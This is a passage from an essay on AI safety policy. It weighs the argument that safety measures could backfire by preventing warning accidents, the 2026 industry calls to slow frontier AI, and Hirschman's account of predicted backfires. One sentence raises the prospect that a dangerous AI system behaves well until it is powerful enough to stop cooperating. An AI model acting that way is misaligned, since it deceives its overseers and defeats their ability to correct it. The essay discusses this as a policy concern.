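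Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. Such reasoning could easily justify letting people die. By a rough calculation, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an average of 8,000 of the world's eight billion lives, which would outweigh an accident that kills 1,000. But nobody can estimate an accident's effect on the chance of extinction anywhere near that precisely.

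They also doubt that leveraging would work. Companies can present a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. Most seriously, there may be no warning, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. They would instead mobilise workers against rapid automation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no case in which unrest over automation led to a lasting ban across a whole field. The Luddites failed, and New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol is a limited exception.

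Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds that a regulator who neglects safety rules in the hope of a useful accident treats the victims merely as a means to help others. She also notes that some dangers build up without small accidents. Before a financial crisis, banks can let their reserves shrink for years while loans from other banks prevent the failures that would have led to stricter rules. In such cases, testing how the whole system copes with a shock is more useful than waiting for something to go wrong.

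In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that leveraging an accident does not mean causing it, or allowing it in the morally relevant sense. That largely answers the ethical objection, but it also greatly weakens the case against prevention. If people should still prevent the accidents they are expected to prevent, the remaining advice is to be ready to act on the ones that happen anyway.

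They also accept that a near miss might be enough. In their story, the safety technology that saved the city in 2030 also produced a near miss, which could have served as a warning without any deaths if near misses had to be reported. The Hugging Face break-in may have been such a warning, since it injured nobody and led to proposals for stricter reporting, though not to a ban.

### Would slowing down make things worse?

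If the climber argument does not apply to a pause, it matters whether slowing AI would backfire. This became a practical question in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI progress, Fortune (2026) reported. The statement did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

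Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees wanted governments involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while most of the danger remains.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked the United States not to sell powerful AI chips to China. His second essay, in November, proposed a legal waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted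 a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The main objection to slowing AI development is that it would help China. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report in which House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not stop AI development without losing its edge. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that the Chinese government adviser Gao Wen said "development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao's remarks suggest that China would not readily join a slowdown.

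Losing a lead is a side effect of slowing down, and a serious one for anyone who values the lead. For the slowdown to backfire as a safety measure, it would have to make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a careful company's next model carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and slowing down would cut this to 5 per cent. But with probability *q*, a careless rival would take the lead with a model that carries a 20 per cent risk. The overall risk, in per cent, is then

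5 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q* = 5 + 15*q*,

which is more than 10 only if *q* is above one third. The case against slowing therefore depends on how likely the rival is to catch up, how much more careless it is, and how much safer the extra time makes the leader's model. A 14-day wait is unlikely to cost a company a lead of several months, but it may not buy much safety either.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues the opposite. Countries that drop their safeguards to win the race endanger everyone, it claims, so deregulation backfires as a security policy. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. The newspaper has an obvious interest in opposing American controls on China, but the experts' point holds for any danger that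 crosses borders.

American companies also have a commercial interest in how fast AI develops. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks why the industry should police itself. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the pace of development itself, but it would still need other countries to cooperate.

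A badly designed pause could backfire even if nobody else gained from it. Sterri and Skjelbred, who want a ban on research, warn that banning only the use of AI would let investors keep funding more powerful systems in private. When the ban ended, those systems would arrive all at once, before society had tested the intermediate versions. Other critics fear that enforcing a worldwide ban would require a global police state.

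### Hirschman and the habit of predicting backfires

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) shows in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* that critics have predicted since at least the French Revolution that reforms would backfire. He identified three standard objections to reform, all of which appear in the debate about AI.

| Objection | Claim about the reform | Example from the AI debate |
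|---|---|---|
| Perversity | It makes the problem worse | Slowing down gives the lead to a more careless rival |
| Futility | It changes nothing | A ban in Europe has little effect if America and China continue |
| Jeopardy | It endangers something else of value | A moratorium costs the United States its competitive edge |

Hirschman associated these objections mainly with conservatives but noted that people of any political view use them against policies they oppose. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) also finds them on both the left and right. Abiri's criticism of deregulation is also a perversity argument.

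Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist, but thought they were much rarer than critics claimed. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. For example, seat belts may make some drivers less careful. If belts halve the chance of dying in a crash and crashes rise by 10 per cent, deaths still fall by 45 per cent. Deaths would rise only if crashes more than doubled.

Hirschman had also seen people repeat a claim of this kind without checking it. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. By most local accounts, it had instead led landowners to evict them, making them poorer. When Hirschman examined the historical record, he found that the reform had achieved several useful things.

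A backfire claim becomes evidence when someone shows how the harm arises and measures it against the benefit. It is more convincing if the same reasoning would not count against every other reform. The climber argument meets these standards fairly well, because it has a clear mechanism and many precautions fall outside it. But nobody has shown that any particular AI safety measure will make the first large failure worse, let alone by how much. The claim that slowing down helps a careless rival also has a plausible mechanism, but most politicians who make it do not estimate the three quantities in the calculation above.

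Hirschman had another reason for expecting few perverse effects. Governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice when a measure backfires and correct it. His argument applies to most of the harm that AI has caused so far, but not to a failure that kills everyone, which is the case that worries Cappelen and colleagues most.

Acting on a backfire argument can also do harm. In the early nineteenth century, critics of England's Poor Laws said that helping the poor encouraged idleness and created more poverty, so in 1834 Parliament made people enter harsh workhouses to get help. The cruelty of the workhouses provoked riots and discredited the critics' argument for decades. Anyone who withholds a working AI safeguard because of the climber argument takes a similar risk. People would lose the safeguard's protection at once, while the benefit depends on premises that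 nobody has tested.
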